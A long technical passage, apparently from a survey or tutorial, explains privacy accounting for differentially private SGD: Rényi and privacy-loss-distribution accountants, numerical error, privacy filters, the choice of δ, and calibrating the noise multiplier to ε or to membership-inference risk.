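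*Optimal Conversion from Zero-Concentrated to Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Chen, Pandey and Awan, 2026) measures this loss for a plain Gaussian release without sampling. Such a release reveals exactly as much as one draw from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean either 0 or μ. Its Rényi divergence at order α is αμ²/2. The paper keeps only the fact that the divergence is at most αμ²/2 at every order, and finds the smallest μ that this bound guarantees. The result is always larger than the original μ, by about 25% when μ is small and by up to a factor of 2 when it is large. These constants are sharp, and randomised response again attains them.

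Tracking the whole distribution of the loss avoids this waste, and for Poisson sampling with add-or-remove neighbours it never does worse than tracking moments. It can do worse for fixed-size batches under replace-one neighbours, which Bok (2026) studies in *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*. In that setting, an accountant that tracks the whole distribution needs a pair of distributions that is the worst case for every ε at once. A Rényi accountant needs a worst case for only one order at a time, so it can use a less pessimistic pair. Bok's bound gives a smaller ε for several training set-ups, but not all.

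### A grid of orders that stops too early

Software evaluates the formula for ε at a finite list of orders. The 2016 limit of λ = 32 is not always high enough, because the best order rises as the number of steps falls or the noise grows.

Suppose the running case stops after one epoch, or 100 steps. With λ limited to 32, the Markov conversion gives ε = 0.37. Almost all of that comes from the tail bound's term ln(1/δ)/32, which is 0.36 however much noise the training adds. With a longer list of orders, the best order is about 146, just below the point where the benefit of sampling disappears, and ε is 0.13. The improved conversion reduces the part of ε that doesn't depend on the noise, but doesn't eliminate it.

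This mistake doesn't weaken the privacy protection, because every order gives a valid guarantee and a short list only makes ε too large. But it can hurt the model, because someone calibrating noise to a small ε may add far more than necessary or conclude that no amount of noise is enough. The list is too short if the best order is the last one on it.

### Stopping on a running value of epsilon

An accountant can report ε after every step, and the implementation of Abadi and colleagues keeps training as long as the reported ε and δ stay within a preset limit. This is harmless when σ and q are constant, because each step adds the same known amount to the accountant's total and the stopping step can be computed in advance.

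Theorem 2 doesn't cover the reported ε when the decision to stop depends on the outputs. Suppose an analyst plans for up to 100 epochs, watches the model, stops when the results look good, and reports the ε shown at that moment. For each epoch fixed in advance, the privacy loss exceeds the displayed ε with probability at most δ. But a stopping rule that reacts to the outputs can favour the epochs at which the privacy loss happens to be high, and the small failure probabilities of the different epochs can then add up.

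One simple remedy is to report the ε of the longest run that the plan allowed, which is 1.04 with the improved conversion. This is valid because a run that stops early reveals no more than the full run would have. Another simple remedy is to make the displayed ε hold at all 100 epochs at once by giving each epoch a δ of 0.0000001, so that the failure probabilities add up to at most 0.00001. Under the Markov conversion, this raises the ε at the end of training from 1.26 to 1.48, but an analyst who stops early can report the smaller value displayed at that point.

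A rule of this second kind is a privacy odometer, a running bound on the privacy loss that stays valid whenever the analyst decides to stop. Ryan Rogers and colleagues introduced it in 2016 together with the privacy filter, which fixes the budget beforehand and halts the process before the next release would exceed it. Filters matter most when the analyst also wants to change σ or q based on how training is going, for example by reducing the noise once progress slows.

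Vitaly Feldman and Tijana Zrnic showed in 2021 that a filter based on log moments gives the same bound as composition with σ and q fixed in advance. The proof slightly modifies the one for composition. For each step, consider exp(λL − K(λ)), where K(λ) is computed from the σ and q that the analyst has just chosen. Given everything released so far, its average is at most 1, so the product over all steps also averages at most 1, even though the choices depended on earlier outputs. If the filter keeps the running total of K(λ) below a budget b on every possible path, then the average of exp(λL) for the whole process is at most e^b, and the conversion to ε and δ is unchanged.

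In the running case, the analyst could fix order 17 before training and set a budget of 8.86, which certifies ε = 1.04. A step at σ = 4 uses 0.00089 of the budget and a step at σ = 3 uses 0.00163, so one step at the lower noise uses nearly as much as two at the higher. This version of the argument requires the analyst to commit to one order at the start, because picking whichever order looks best at the end would be another decision that depends on the outputs.

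*f-Differential Privacy Filters* (Tran, Koskela and colleagues, 2026) and *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) independently prove that the same filter does not work when built on the full distribution of the loss, even though that distribution gives smaller values of ε. Such a filter would combine the distributions of the steps taken so far and halt before the result crossed the budget.

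The counterexample of Tran and colleagues uses the same sampled Gaussian steps as DP-SGD, with q = 0.5. After a first step at σ = 0.77, the analyst can continue with two steps at σ = 0.5, or with one step at σ = 10 and one at σ = 0.1. One continuation reveals more to an observer who tolerates few false alarms, the other to an observer who tolerates more. Each plan stays within the budget if the analyst commits to it beforehand, but an analyst who chooses after seeing the first output can match each continuation to the outputs where it reveals most, and the combined process then exceeds the budget.

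Regehr and colleagues show that, apart from some degenerate cases, the natural filter is valid for every budget only if any two sequences of permitted releases can be ranked, with one at least as revealing as the other to every observer. Plain Gaussian releases meet this condition, but most realistic collections don't. When the budget is a single pair (ε, δ), the process still satisfies differential privacy, with both parameters multiplied by a factor that grows only polylogarithmically in 1/ε, 1/δ and the number of rounds.

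The valid filter for plain Gaussian releases does not help with DP-SGD because it cannot account for sampling. Regehr and colleagues note that a Poisson-sampled Gaussian step has the same Gaussian parameter, 1/σ, at every sampling rate. In the running case, the parameters combine to √10,000/4 = 25, which gives no meaningful protection. Tran and colleagues use a central limit theorem to build an approximate Gaussian filter that accounts for sampling, but it underestimates the privacy loss at realistic sampling rates. For training that adjusts its noise or cohort size along the way, the filter based on log moments is still the one to use, although a run with a fixed schedule can get a smaller ε from the full distribution.

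## Tracking the whole distribution of the privacy loss

When σ and q stay fixed throughout a run, a computer can calculate ε without using moments. It stores the distribution of one step's privacy loss as a long list of probabilities, combines 10,000 copies of it and reads ε off the result. In the running case this gives ε = 0.947, compared with 1.035 for the improved conversion from moments, for the same training. At ε = 1.035, this method would allow about 18% more steps.

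Zhu, Dong and Wang (2021), in *Optimal Accounting of Differential Privacy via Characteristic Function*, quantify how much tightness is lost in converting moments to an (ε, δ) guarantee. At δ = 0.3, a Gaussian release with σ = 1 achieves ε = 0.277, but no conversion from its Rényi bound can give less than 0.471, because a form of randomised response satisfies the same bound and has an ε that large.

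### The smallest δ for each ε

Let P and Q be the output distributions on two neighbouring datasets. Differential privacy requires P(S) − e^ε Q(S) ≤ δ for every set S of outcomes, so the smallest valid δ is the largest value that the left side can take. This maximum is the hockey-stick divergence at threshold e^ε:

H(P‖Q; e^ε) = max over S of [P(S) − e^ε Q(S)] = Σ max(0, P(o) − e^ε Q(o)), summed over all outcomes o.

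The second form holds because the worst set contains exactly the outcomes with P(o) > e^ε Q(o), which are those with a privacy loss above ε. Adding any other outcome would not increase the difference. The name comes from the graph of max(0, x − e^ε), which is flat and then rises like the blade of a hockey stick.

Factoring P(o) out of each term turns the sum into E[max(0, 1 − e^(ε − L))], the exact condition given earlier for a single release. The distribution of L, with outcomes drawn from P, is the privacy loss distribution (PLD). It determines δ for every ε, so the final conversion to (ε, δ) adds no error if the calculation keeps the whole distribution.

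### Pairs of distributions that cover every dataset

A PLD describes one pair of datasets, but a privacy guarantee has to cover every neighbouring pair. Zhu and colleagues therefore use a dominating pair of distributions. P and Q dominate a mechanism if, at every threshold a ≥ 0, H(P‖Q; a) is at least as large as the same divergence between the mechanism's outputs on any two neighbouring datasets. P and Q need not be output distributions of the mechanism.

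If (P₁, Q₁) dominates one step and (P₂, Q₂) dominates the next, then the product pair, which draws independently from each, dominates the two steps together, even if the second step depends on the first output. The proof replaces one step at a time with its dominating pair.

1. Fix the first output o₁. The second step then contributes p₁(o₁) times its own hockey-stick divergence at threshold a × q₁(o₁)/p₁(o₁). Replacing the second step with (P₂, Q₂) can only increase this.
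2. The second output no longer depends on the first. Now fix the second output, and the same argument replaces the first step with (P₁, Q₁).

The threshold in step 1 can be any positive number, and it falls below 1 when the first output has a high enough loss. The definition therefore includes thresholds below 1, even though they correspond to negative values of ε, which nobody would report.

Under a product pair, the privacy losses of the steps are independent and add up. The distribution of a sum of independent quantities is the convolution of their distributions, so the PLD of the whole run is the T-fold convolution of the one-step PLD with itself.

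### Removing and adding a record

The one-dimensional pair from the one-step analysis dominates a step of DP-SGD in only one direction. In the "remove" direction, the real dataset contains the record and its neighbour does not, so P is the mixture and Q is the plain Gaussian. In the "add" direction, P is the plain Gaussian and Q is the mixture. The order is easy to get wrong. *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (2026) corrects an earlier theorem that reversed it, although the theorem's proof had the order right.

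For a single step, the remove direction gives the larger δ at every ε ≥ 0, so composing it alone seems safe. In general it is not. For any two distributions,

H(P‖Q; a) = 1 − a + a × H(Q‖P; 1/a).

If one direction is worse at every threshold above 1, it is better at every threshold below 1. Composition uses both ranges, so which direction is worse can change after a few steps.

*Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* (Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues, 2024) shows that a composed subsampled mechanism can have no single ordered pair of datasets that is the worst case at every ε. Its example is a mechanism that releases one bit. Without the record, the bit is 0 with probability 3/4. With the record and a sampling rate of 1/2, it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. After one step at e^ε = 4/3, removing the record requires δ = 1/6 and adding it requires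 1/12. After two steps at the same ε, removing still requires 1/6, but adding requires 11/48. After two steps at e^ε = 2, removing requires 1/8 and adding requires 1/16.

The remedy is to compose each direction separately and report the larger ε, as Google's differential privacy library does. In the running case, removing gives ε = 0.947 and adding gives 0.937. Lebeda and colleagues conjecture that removing is always the worse direction for Gaussian noise with Poisson sampling. They found no counterexample over a wide range of settings but have no proof, so computing both is still worthwhile, and the second calculation takes little compute.

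### From one step to 10,000

In the remove direction, an output z has the loss

L(z) = ln(1 − q + q × exp((2z − 1)/(2σ²))).

The loss increases with z, so the probability that the loss falls in a given interval equals the probability that z falls in the corresponding interval, which we can compute from the normal distribution function. In the running example, the loss of one step has a standard deviation of about 0.0025.

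Koskela, Jälkö and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Differential Privacy for Discrete-Valued Mechanisms and for the Subsampled Gaussian Mechanism*, describe the basic procedure.

1. Lay an evenly spaced grid of n loss values from −B to B, with spacing h.
2. Move the probability between neighbouring grid points onto the grid in a way that can only overstate δ. The simplest way is to round every loss up.
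3. Convolve the resulting list with itself T times, using the fast Fourier transform.
4. For a given ε, add up p × (1 − e^(ε − s)) over all grid values s above ε, where p is the probability at s. The sum is δ.
5. To find ε for a given δ, repeat step 4 with different values of ε. Newton's method needs less than half the time of repeated halving.
6. Do the same for the other direction and keep the larger ε.

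The Fourier transform makes step 3 practical. Convolving two lists of n numbers directly takes about n² multiplications, but after the transform a convolution becomes an entry-by-entry product. To compose T steps, we raise each transformed entry to the power T and transform back once, so on a given grid, composing 10,000 steps takes no more computation than composing ten.

*Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT* bounds the rounding error for runs that combine different mechanisms, so the method also covers training in which σ or q changes at steps chosen in advance.

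### Where the errors enter

A finite grid cuts off the part of the loss distribution beyond B. The Fourier transform adds a related error because it treats the grid as a circle, so a total loss just above B reappears near −B, where it contributes nothing to δ. This error makes the guarantee look better than it is, so an accountant has to bound it and add the bound to δ.

Koskela and colleagues limit both effects with the same kind of tail bound that the moments accountant uses. The probability that the total loss exceeds B is at most exp(T × K(λ) − λB), and a similar expression bounds the lower tail. With their choice of λ = B/2 and a grid that extends to B = 8, the bound is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ in the running case, which is negligible next to δ = 0.00001.

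Rounding error is harder to control because it accumulates over the T steps. Rounding every loss up raises it by h/2 on average, so with a spacing h of 0.00003, the total loss over 10,000 steps rises by about 0.15, and ε rises by the same amount. Rounding down gives a lower bound, so Koskela and colleagues can limit the true value to a range, but h must shrink in proportion to 1/T to keep that range narrow.

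Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021), in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*, remove the systematic part of the rounding error. They round to the nearest grid point and then shift the whole grid slightly, so that the rounded loss has the same mean as the original. Each step's error now averages zero, and over many steps the errors partly cancel, just as the privacy losses do. The total error grows with √T instead of T. To keep the error in ε below ε_err and the error in δ below δ_err, it is enough to set

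h = ε_err / √((T/2) × ln(12/δ_err)).

For the running case with ε_err = 0.01 and δ_err = 10⁻⁸, this allows a spacing of 0.00003 on a grid from about −3.4 to 3.4, or roughly 220,000 points. The guarantee is the upper end of the error band, here about 0.957, because the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

With a grid this coarse, the running time grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors, compared with T^1.5 for the best earlier method. In a test at σ = 0.8 and q = 0.004, the earlier Fourier accountant became unstable beyond 2,000 steps, while the new one kept working.

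Double-precision floating-point numbers resolve probabilities only to about 10⁻¹⁵, which limits how small δ can be. The software of Gopi and colleagues accepts only values of δ above 10⁻¹⁰.

In *Connect the Dots*, Doroshenko, Ghazi and colleagues (2022) improve the pessimistic rounding. They compute the exact one-step δ at each grid point, plot it against e^ε, and join the points with straight lines. The true curve is convex, so the lines never fall below it and give a valid upper bound. This bound is the tightest possible for that grid, because any other pessimistic distribution on the same grid has a curve that is also straight between grid points and at least as high at each of them.

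This method splits each outcome's probability between the two grid points on either side of its privacy loss, in proportions that keep the total probability equal to 1 on both datasets. On the grid above, this raises the mean total loss by less than 0.000001 over 10,000 steps, compared with 0.15 for rounding up.

Doroshenko and colleagues tested the method at σ = 1 and q = 0.01. It matched the accuracy of Google's rounding-up implementation while using a grid about 67 times coarser, and it ran about 300 times faster. It was tighter and faster than Microsoft's implementation of the mean-matching method at the same grid spacing, and it gave comparable results when its grid was nearly seven times coarser.

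### Treating the whole run as one Gaussian release

A sum of many small independent losses is close to normal, so it can be approximated without tracking its whole distribution. Jinshuo Dong, Aaron Roth and Weijie Su developed this approach in *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019). They measure privacy by comparing it with the difficulty of telling whether a single draw came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or mean μ, both with variance 1. The privacy loss of that draw is normal with mean μ²/2 and variance μ².

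For one sampled step with small q, the loss has a variance of about q²(exp(1/σ²) − 1) and a mean of half that. Multiplying by T and matching the variances gives the formula that *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) applies to DP-SGD:

μ = q√(T(exp(1/σ²) − 1)).

The guarantee then follows from the exact expression for a Gaussian release,

δ = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε × Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ),

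where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. In the running case, q√T = 1 and exp(1/16) − 1 = 0.0645, so μ = 0.254. Solving for δ = 0.00001 gives ε = 0.942. A pocket calculator comes within half a percent of the numerical accountant's 0.947.

But 0.942 is below the true value, so training at σ = 4 does not satisfy it. The loss distribution in the remove direction is skewed, because an unusually large z is strong evidence that the record was in the cohort. The sum of 10,000 such losses is still slightly skewed, while a normal distribution is symmetric. The approximation falls between the values for the two directions, 0.937 and 0.947, and the guarantee depends on the larger one.

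The underlying theorem describes a limit in which T grows while q√T approaches a constant. It gives no bound on the error for a particular run, so the formula can't certify an ε even when it is accurate. The formula is inaccurate when the noise and sampling rate are both low. Lebeda and colleagues list numerical values of ε for σ = 0.8, q = 0.001 and 10,000 steps, where μ is 0.194. The other two columns give the results of the Gaussian formula and the improved Rényi conversion, at integer orders, for the same run.

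| δ | Gaussian approximation | Numerical accountant | Rényi accountant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.81 | 0.96 | 1.72 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.90 | 1.19 | 2.05 |

The approximation understates ε by 12% at δ = 10⁻⁵ and by 24% at 10⁻⁷, since a smaller δ depends more on the tail, where the skew matters most. A record takes part in only about ten steps of this run, and at σ = 0.8 each reveals a lot, so the total privacy loss comes from a few large losses rather than many small ones. Gopi and colleagues plot the same sampling rate and noise at δ = 10⁻⁷ and also find that the Gaussian approximation falls well below the true ε.

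The Rényi accountant overestimates the privacy loss by far more here than in the running case. At this noise level, the benefit of sampling runs out near order 10, so at δ = 10⁻⁵ the best order is only 8 and the tail term stays large.

### Choosing an accountant

For the running case, the three approaches compare as follows.

| Method | ε | Status of the result | Effect of a longer run on computing time |
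|---|---|---|---|
| Rényi accountant, improved conversion | 1.035 | Upper bound | None |
| PLD with Fourier transform | 0.947 | Upper bound, up to a chosen grid error | Grows roughly as √T |
| Gaussian approximation | 0.942 | Estimate, slightly too low | None |

Zhu and colleagues avoid the grid for composition in a variant of the PLD approach that tracks the average of exp(iλL), where i is the imaginary unit. This is the moments accountant's quantity at imaginary orders. Its logarithm adds up across steps, as in the moments accountant, but unlike the moments it always exists and determines the whole distribution. One numerical integration at the end gives δ. The method is very fast for plain Gaussian or Laplace noise, where the average has a closed form, but slower than the Fourier accountants for Poisson-sampled Gaussian steps, where it has none.

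Users rarely have to implement any of this themselves. Bok notes that Opacus, a library for private training in PyTorch, and JAX-Privacy, its counterpart for JAX, both include Rényi and PLD-type accountants. Google's dp_accounting library also provides PLD accounting. A good reason to use a maintained library is that a privacy bug often looks like success, because training runs smoothly and accuracy goes up (*JAX-Privacy*, 2026).

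For DP-SGD with Poisson sampling and a fixed schedule, a PLD accountant is the natural default. Under add-or-remove neighbours, its ε is never larger than a Rényi accountant's, apart from grid error, and it needs negligible computation compared with training. It also works for some mechanisms whose privacy loss has no finite moments, for which a Rényi accountant gives no guarantee. Fixed-size batches under replace-one neighbours are the exception, as noted earlier.

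Rényi accounting is still useful in a few situations. It supports the filters described earlier, which let an analyst adjust the noise in response to training results. It also works when only a bound on a mechanism's moments is known. And it can help check a PLD accountant. If the PLD accountant gives a larger ε than a Rényi accountant for the same Poisson-sampled run, the grid is too coarse or something else is wrong. Gopi and colleagues suggest using the Rényi bound to decide how wide the grid has to be.

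A Rényi accountant is also safer when δ is extremely small, because it uses only the logarithm of δ. The example from Ponomareva and colleagues, which turned a per-example guarantee into one for a whole user, needed δ = 10⁻²⁴ per example, far below the Fourier software's floor of 10⁻¹⁰.

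## Solving for the noise multiplier

An accountant computes ε from a noise multiplier σ. When someone sets up a training run, ε and δ are usually fixed in advance, and they need to find the smallest σ that satisfies them. No formula inverts a tight accountant, so people usually run the accountant several times with different values of σ.

### The search

In *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy*, Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2024) write noise calibration as a minimisation over σ alone, which a binary search solves.

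1. Fix δ, q, T, the neighbouring relation and the way of drawing batches.
2. Pick any σ and run the accountant. Double σ until ε is at or below the target, and halve it until ε is above the target. The two values bracket the answer.
3. Run the accountant at the midpoint. If ε is above the target, the midpoint becomes the lower end of the bracket. Otherwise it becomes the upper end.
4. Repeat step 3 until the bracket is as narrow as needed, for example 0.01.
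5. Take the upper end, round it up, and run the accountant once more on exactly the value that the training code will use.

The search relies on ε never rising as σ rises. Adding independent Gaussian noise of variance (σ′² − σ²)C² to the noisy sum from a step with noise multiplier σ gives the same distribution as a step with a larger multiplier σ′. The added noise doesn't depend on the data, so the noisier sum can't reveal more. Replacing the steps one at a time extends this result to the whole run.

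Raising σ should lower ε, but the accountant's grid error can make the computed ε depart from this rule, so narrowing the bracket on σ further than that error allows is pointless. If doubling σ stops lowering ε while ε is still above the target, a Rényi accountant's list of orders is probably too short.

The target in the running case is ε = 1.26. An accountant that tracks the whole distribution gives ε = 0.947 at σ = 4, so that much noise is more than enough. At σ = 2 it gives ε = 2.16, which is too high, so the search continues between σ = 2 and σ = 4.

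| σ tried | ε | Bracket afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.32 | 3 to 4 |
| 3.5 | 1.10 | 3 to 3.5 |
| 3.25 | 1.20 | 3 to 3.25 |
| 3.125 | 1.258 | 3 to 3.125 |
| 3.0625 | 1.29 | 3.0625 to 3.125 |

After five bisection steps, the upper end of the bracket is 3.125, within 0.2% of the final answer, 3.12. Rounding down to 3.1 would raise ε to about 1.27, above the promised value. Inverting the Gaussian approximation gives σ = 3.10, and using this as the lower end of the bracket shortens the search.

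Dong and Özgür list the same 3.12 for this target under Poisson sampling, where the 2016 analysis needed σ = 4. This lowers the noise's standard deviation by 22% and its variance by 39%. The training algorithm is unchanged, so the whole reduction comes from better accounting. A Rényi accountant with the improved conversion needs about 3.37, so the conversion provides about three quarters of the reduction in variance, and tracking the whole distribution provides the rest.

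### Choosing δ

The search requires choosing δ first. According to *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025), practitioners typically fix δ between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵ and then adjust the noise to reach the ε they want. The usual rules set δ based on N, the number of protected units (users, if the guarantee is per user). Kulynych and colleagues give the convention as 1/(cN) for some c above 1, and Ponomareva and colleagues suggest N^(−1.1). These rules treat N as public.

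With 60,000 records, N^(−1.1) is 5.5 × 10⁻⁶, about half the running case's δ of 10⁻⁵. Using this smaller δ while keeping ε = 1.26 raises σ from 3.12 to 3.22. At the same ε, δ = 10⁻⁶ needs σ = 3.50 and δ = 10⁻⁸ needs σ = 4.18, so making δ a thousand times smaller takes about a third more noise. Halving ε instead raises σ to 5.75, a much larger increase.

Experiments show the same asymmetry. On a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits, Abadi and colleagues reached 90% accuracy both at ε = 0.5 with δ = 0.00001 and at ε = 0.25 with δ = 0.01. Making δ a thousand times larger only halved ε, and a δ of 0.01 is far too large for a dataset of this size, so there is little reason to choose a larger δ to reduce ε.

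Tying δ to N favours smaller datasets, as *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) concludes for δ = 1/N. For given q, σ and T, the relation between ε and δ doesn't depend on N. With σ = 3.12 and the running case's q and T, the N^(−1.1) rule gives an ε of about 1.3 for 60,000 records and about 1.5 for a million. The noise hides each record equally well in both runs, and ε is lower for the smaller dataset only because the rule allows a larger δ.

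Anyone comparing the two runs should recompute ε for both at the same δ. This takes one accountant run for each, because σ determines the whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs. *Coupling public and private gradient provably helps optimization* (2023) does this for its own results, keeping σ fixed and converting each ε at δ = 0.00001 to the ε at δ = N^(−1.1).

### What Theorem 1 explains, and why it can't set σ

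Theorem 1 of Abadi and colleagues looks like a formula for the noise. It states that there are constants c₁ and c₂ such that, for any ε below c₁q²T, DP-SGD is (ε, δ)-private if

σ ≥ c₂ × q√(T ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The formula is a good guide to how σ scales. The table changes one quantity at a time from the running case, where σ = 3.12, and compares the σ that the formula predicts with the σ that a tight accountant requires.

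| Change | Predicted σ | Required σ |
|---|---|---|
| ε halved to 0.63 | 6.24 | 5.75 |
| T doubled to 20,000 | 4.41 | 4.35 |
| δ lowered to 10⁻⁶ | 3.42 | 3.50 |
| δ lowered to 10⁻⁸ | 3.95 | 4.18 |

Dong and Özgür give values for larger cohorts that follow the same pattern. With δ = 8 × 10⁻⁷, 1,000 steps and a sampling rate of 0.205, σ rises from 4.37 to 7.89, 14.7 and 27.7 as ε falls from 8 to 4, 2 and 1. Each halving of ε multiplies σ by between 1.8 and 1.9. This factor is below 2 partly because one component of ε shrinks with 1/σ² rather than 1/σ. Doubling the steps to 2,000 at ε = 4 raises σ from 7.89 to 11.1, a factor of 1.41.

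The trouble starts with the constants, which the theorem doesn't specify. One can try to recover c₂ from the proof, which bounds the total log moment by Tq²λ²/σ². It then requires this total to be at most λε/2, and exp(−λε/2) to be at most δ. Together these give

σ ≥ 2q√(T ln(1/δ)) / ε,

or σ = 5.4 in the running case, 73% more than the run needs. Even the 2 isn't a proven constant, because the proof inherits the unspecified remainder of Lemma 3. Fitting c₂ to the accountant's 3.12 gives 1.16, but by then someone has already run the accountant.

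The condition on ε matters more. The proof needs λ to be at most σ² ln(1/(qσ)), which keeps it in the range where sampling still reduces the log moment by a factor of q². At the smallest σ that the formula allows, λ equals εσ²/(2q²T), so the requirement becomes

ε ≤ 2q²T × ln(1/(qσ)).

The logarithm varies slowly, and the theorem includes it in c₁. The running case has q²T = 1 and satisfies the condition easily, but many practical runs don't come close to satisfying it. One of the set-ups in Dong and Özgür's list has 391 steps, a sampling rate of 0.0128 and a target of ε = 8 at δ = 1.25 × 10⁻⁵. Its q²T is 0.064, so the condition would limit ε to about 0.6. The formula with the fitted constant of 1.16 gives σ = 0.12 for this run, while the accountant requires 0.566. Training with σ = 0.12 would give the records almost no protection.

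The scaling rules also fail in that regime. Tightening the target from ε = 8 to ε = 3 raises σ only from 0.566 to 0.772, and doubling the number of steps at ε = 8 raises it only from 0.566 to 0.606. When the noise is this small, the privacy loss of a single participation depends so steeply on σ that a small increase in σ produces a large change in ε.

### Several noisy releases in one step

The search returns one σ, but a training step may release several noisy quantities computed from the same cohort, such as a separately clipped gradient for each layer or a count used to choose the next clipping norm. McMahan, Andrew and colleagues (2018) combine their noise levels into a single effective noise multiplier in *A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures*.

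Suppose group g has clipping norm S_g and the noise on its sum has standard deviation s_g. Dividing each group by its own s_g leaves noise of standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. One record's contributions to all the groups, joined into one long vector, then have a length of at most the square root of Σ(S_g/s_g)². This is a single Gaussian release, and multiplying the groups back by s_g afterwards is processing that doesn't use the data. With σ_g = s_g/S_g as the noise multiplier of each group, the effective σ satisfies

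1/σ² = Σ 1/σ_g².

The accountant takes this σ together with the usual q, since the step draws only one cohort.

With ten layers, giving each layer a multiplier of 3.12 would reduce the effective σ to 3.12/√10 = 0.99 and raise ε in the running case above 6. To keep the effective σ at 3.12, each layer needs a multiplier of 3.12 × √10 = 9.87. If each layer's clipping norm is C/√10, the total noise doesn't increase, because a multiplier of 9.87 then adds noise of standard deviation 3.12C to every coordinate, the same as when clipping the whole gradient to C. McMahan and colleagues also suggest dividing the budget according to group size, with σ_g = σ√(D/d_g), where d_g is the number of coordinates in group g and D is the total, so larger groups get smaller multipliers.

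Releasing a clipping count adds little privacy loss by comparison. Suppose each step also releases the number of sampled records whose gradients were shorter than C, so that the training code can adjust C for the next step. One record changes the count by at most 1. With noise of standard deviation 30, which is 5% of an expected cohort of 600, the count adds 1/900 to the sum of inverse squared noise multipliers. To keep the effective σ at 3.12, the multiplier on the gradients must rise to 3.14. A more accurate count, with noise of standard deviation 10, would raise it to 3.28. The clipping norm may depend on earlier noisy counts without affecting ε, as long as the noise on the gradients scales with the norm.

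McMahan and colleagues recommend logging every sampling event and every noisy sum, with its clipping norm and noise level, and computing ε from the log afterwards. Errors in the code that chooses the noise then can't make the privacy estimate wrong. The log also makes it possible to recompute ε for an old run with a later, tighter accountant.

### Calibrating to the success of an attack

So far the target has been an ε, but few people can say what ε = 1.26 means for someone in the data. Kulynych and colleagues propose choosing σ directly to limit the success of a membership inference attack, in which an attacker who knows the training procedure and every other record tries to decide whether a particular record was in the training data. The false-positive rate is the chance of judging the record present when it was absent, and the true-positive rate is the chance of judging it present when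 it was. The advantage is the largest possible value of the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which is 0 if the attacker can only guess and 1 if the attacker can always tell. If the record is equally likely to be present or absent beforehand, the best attack is right with probability (1 + advantage)/2.

People often translate ε into these terms after setting the noise. An (ε, δ) guarantee limits the advantage to

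(e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1),

which for ε = 1.26 allows an attack accuracy of 78%. But a single (ε, δ) pair covers every mechanism that satisfies it, including some far more revealing than DP-SGD. At σ = 3.12 the Gaussian approximation puts the best attack in the running case at 56.5%. The true-positive rates differ as well.

| False-positive rate | Highest true-positive rate allowed by (1.26, 0.00001) | Best attack at σ = 3.12 |
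|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 17.6% | 9.4% |
| 10% | 35.3% | 17.0% |

Calibrating through ε can therefore add much more noise than necessary. Suppose we want to limit attack accuracy to 55%, an advantage of 0.1. The formula above converts this to ε = 0.20, which needs a σ of about 16 in the running case. Calibrating directly to the advantage gives σ = 4.04. The advantage equals the smallest δ that is valid at ε = 0, so the same bisection can find this σ by searching for the value at which that δ is 0.1. With q = 0.001 and 10,000 steps, Kulynych and colleagues found that direct calibration reduced the noise by up to a factor of 3.5.

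They also warn against using the advantage as the only target. A mechanism that publishes each record outright with probability 0.1 has an advantage of only 0.1, but it lets the attacker identify a tenth of the records with no false alarms. Even in DP-SGD, lowering σ to meet an advantage target makes attacks with few false alarms more powerful. These attacks matter most because the attacker can act on an answer that is rarely wrong.

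Kulynych and colleagues therefore recommend fixing a low false-positive rate, such as 1%, and limiting the true-positive rate at that level. The accountant computes the whole curve of error rates from the privacy loss distribution, and the search takes about a minute for 10,000 steps. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of short texts, accuracy was up to 18 percentage points higher than with the usual conversion from ε at the same certified attack risk.

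This gain comes with a larger ε. Suppose someone chose ε = 1.26 to keep the true-positive rate below 3.5% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Direct calibration meets that limit with a σ of about 2.05, but ε at δ = 0.00001 is then about 2.1. The lower noise is justified if the limit at 1% was the only requirement, but not if the person also cared about much rarer and more revealing outputs.

### A formula for random allocation

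*Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) replaces the search with a formula that has a short derivation. The formula applies when training lasts E epochs of M steps each, and each record is used in exactly one randomly chosen step per epoch.

1. In the worst case, an epoch without the record amounts to M independent standard normal values. With the record, one of them, at a random step, is shifted by 1/σ.
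2. The likelihood ratio of the two cases is an average of M independent terms, one per step, each with mean 1 and variance e^(1/σ²) − 1. Its variance, known as the chi-square divergence, is therefore (e^(1/σ²) − 1)/M.
3. Each epoch draws a fresh allocation, so 1 plus the divergence multiplies over the E epochs.
4. The advantage is at most half the square root of the total divergence.

No membership inference attack on the trained model can then have an accuracy above

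1/2 + (1/4) × √((1 + (e^(1/σ²) − 1)/M)^E − 1).

Solving for σ, with a target advantage η of at most 1/2, gives

σ = 1/√( ln(1 + M((1 + 4η²)^(1/E) − 1)) ).

The running case corresponds to M = 100 and E = 100. For η = 0.1, the formula gives σ = 5.10. Ertan and van Dijk also derive the exact advantage as an integral, and a ten-second numerical search on it gives σ = 4.04, the same as the estimate for Poisson sampling above. The formula's σ is 26% higher because step 4 has to hold for any two distributions with the same divergence, and for nearly Gaussian losses it overstates the advantage by a factor of about 1.25.

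The extra noise lowers accuracy somewhat. Ertan and van Dijk trained two image classifiers and fine-tuned a language model on two text datasets, all with η = 0.1. Across these runs, the formula needed 15% to 25% more noise than the exact method, and the exact method's mean accuracy was 0.4 to 2.4 percentage points higher. The formula is best for planning because it takes a microsecond, which makes it easy to compare many schedules. The exact σ is better for the final run, since computing and certifying it took at most about 11 minutes. A single run of an existing numerical accountant for random allocation took between 6.5 minutes and 7 hours at these settings, and searching for σ takes several runs.

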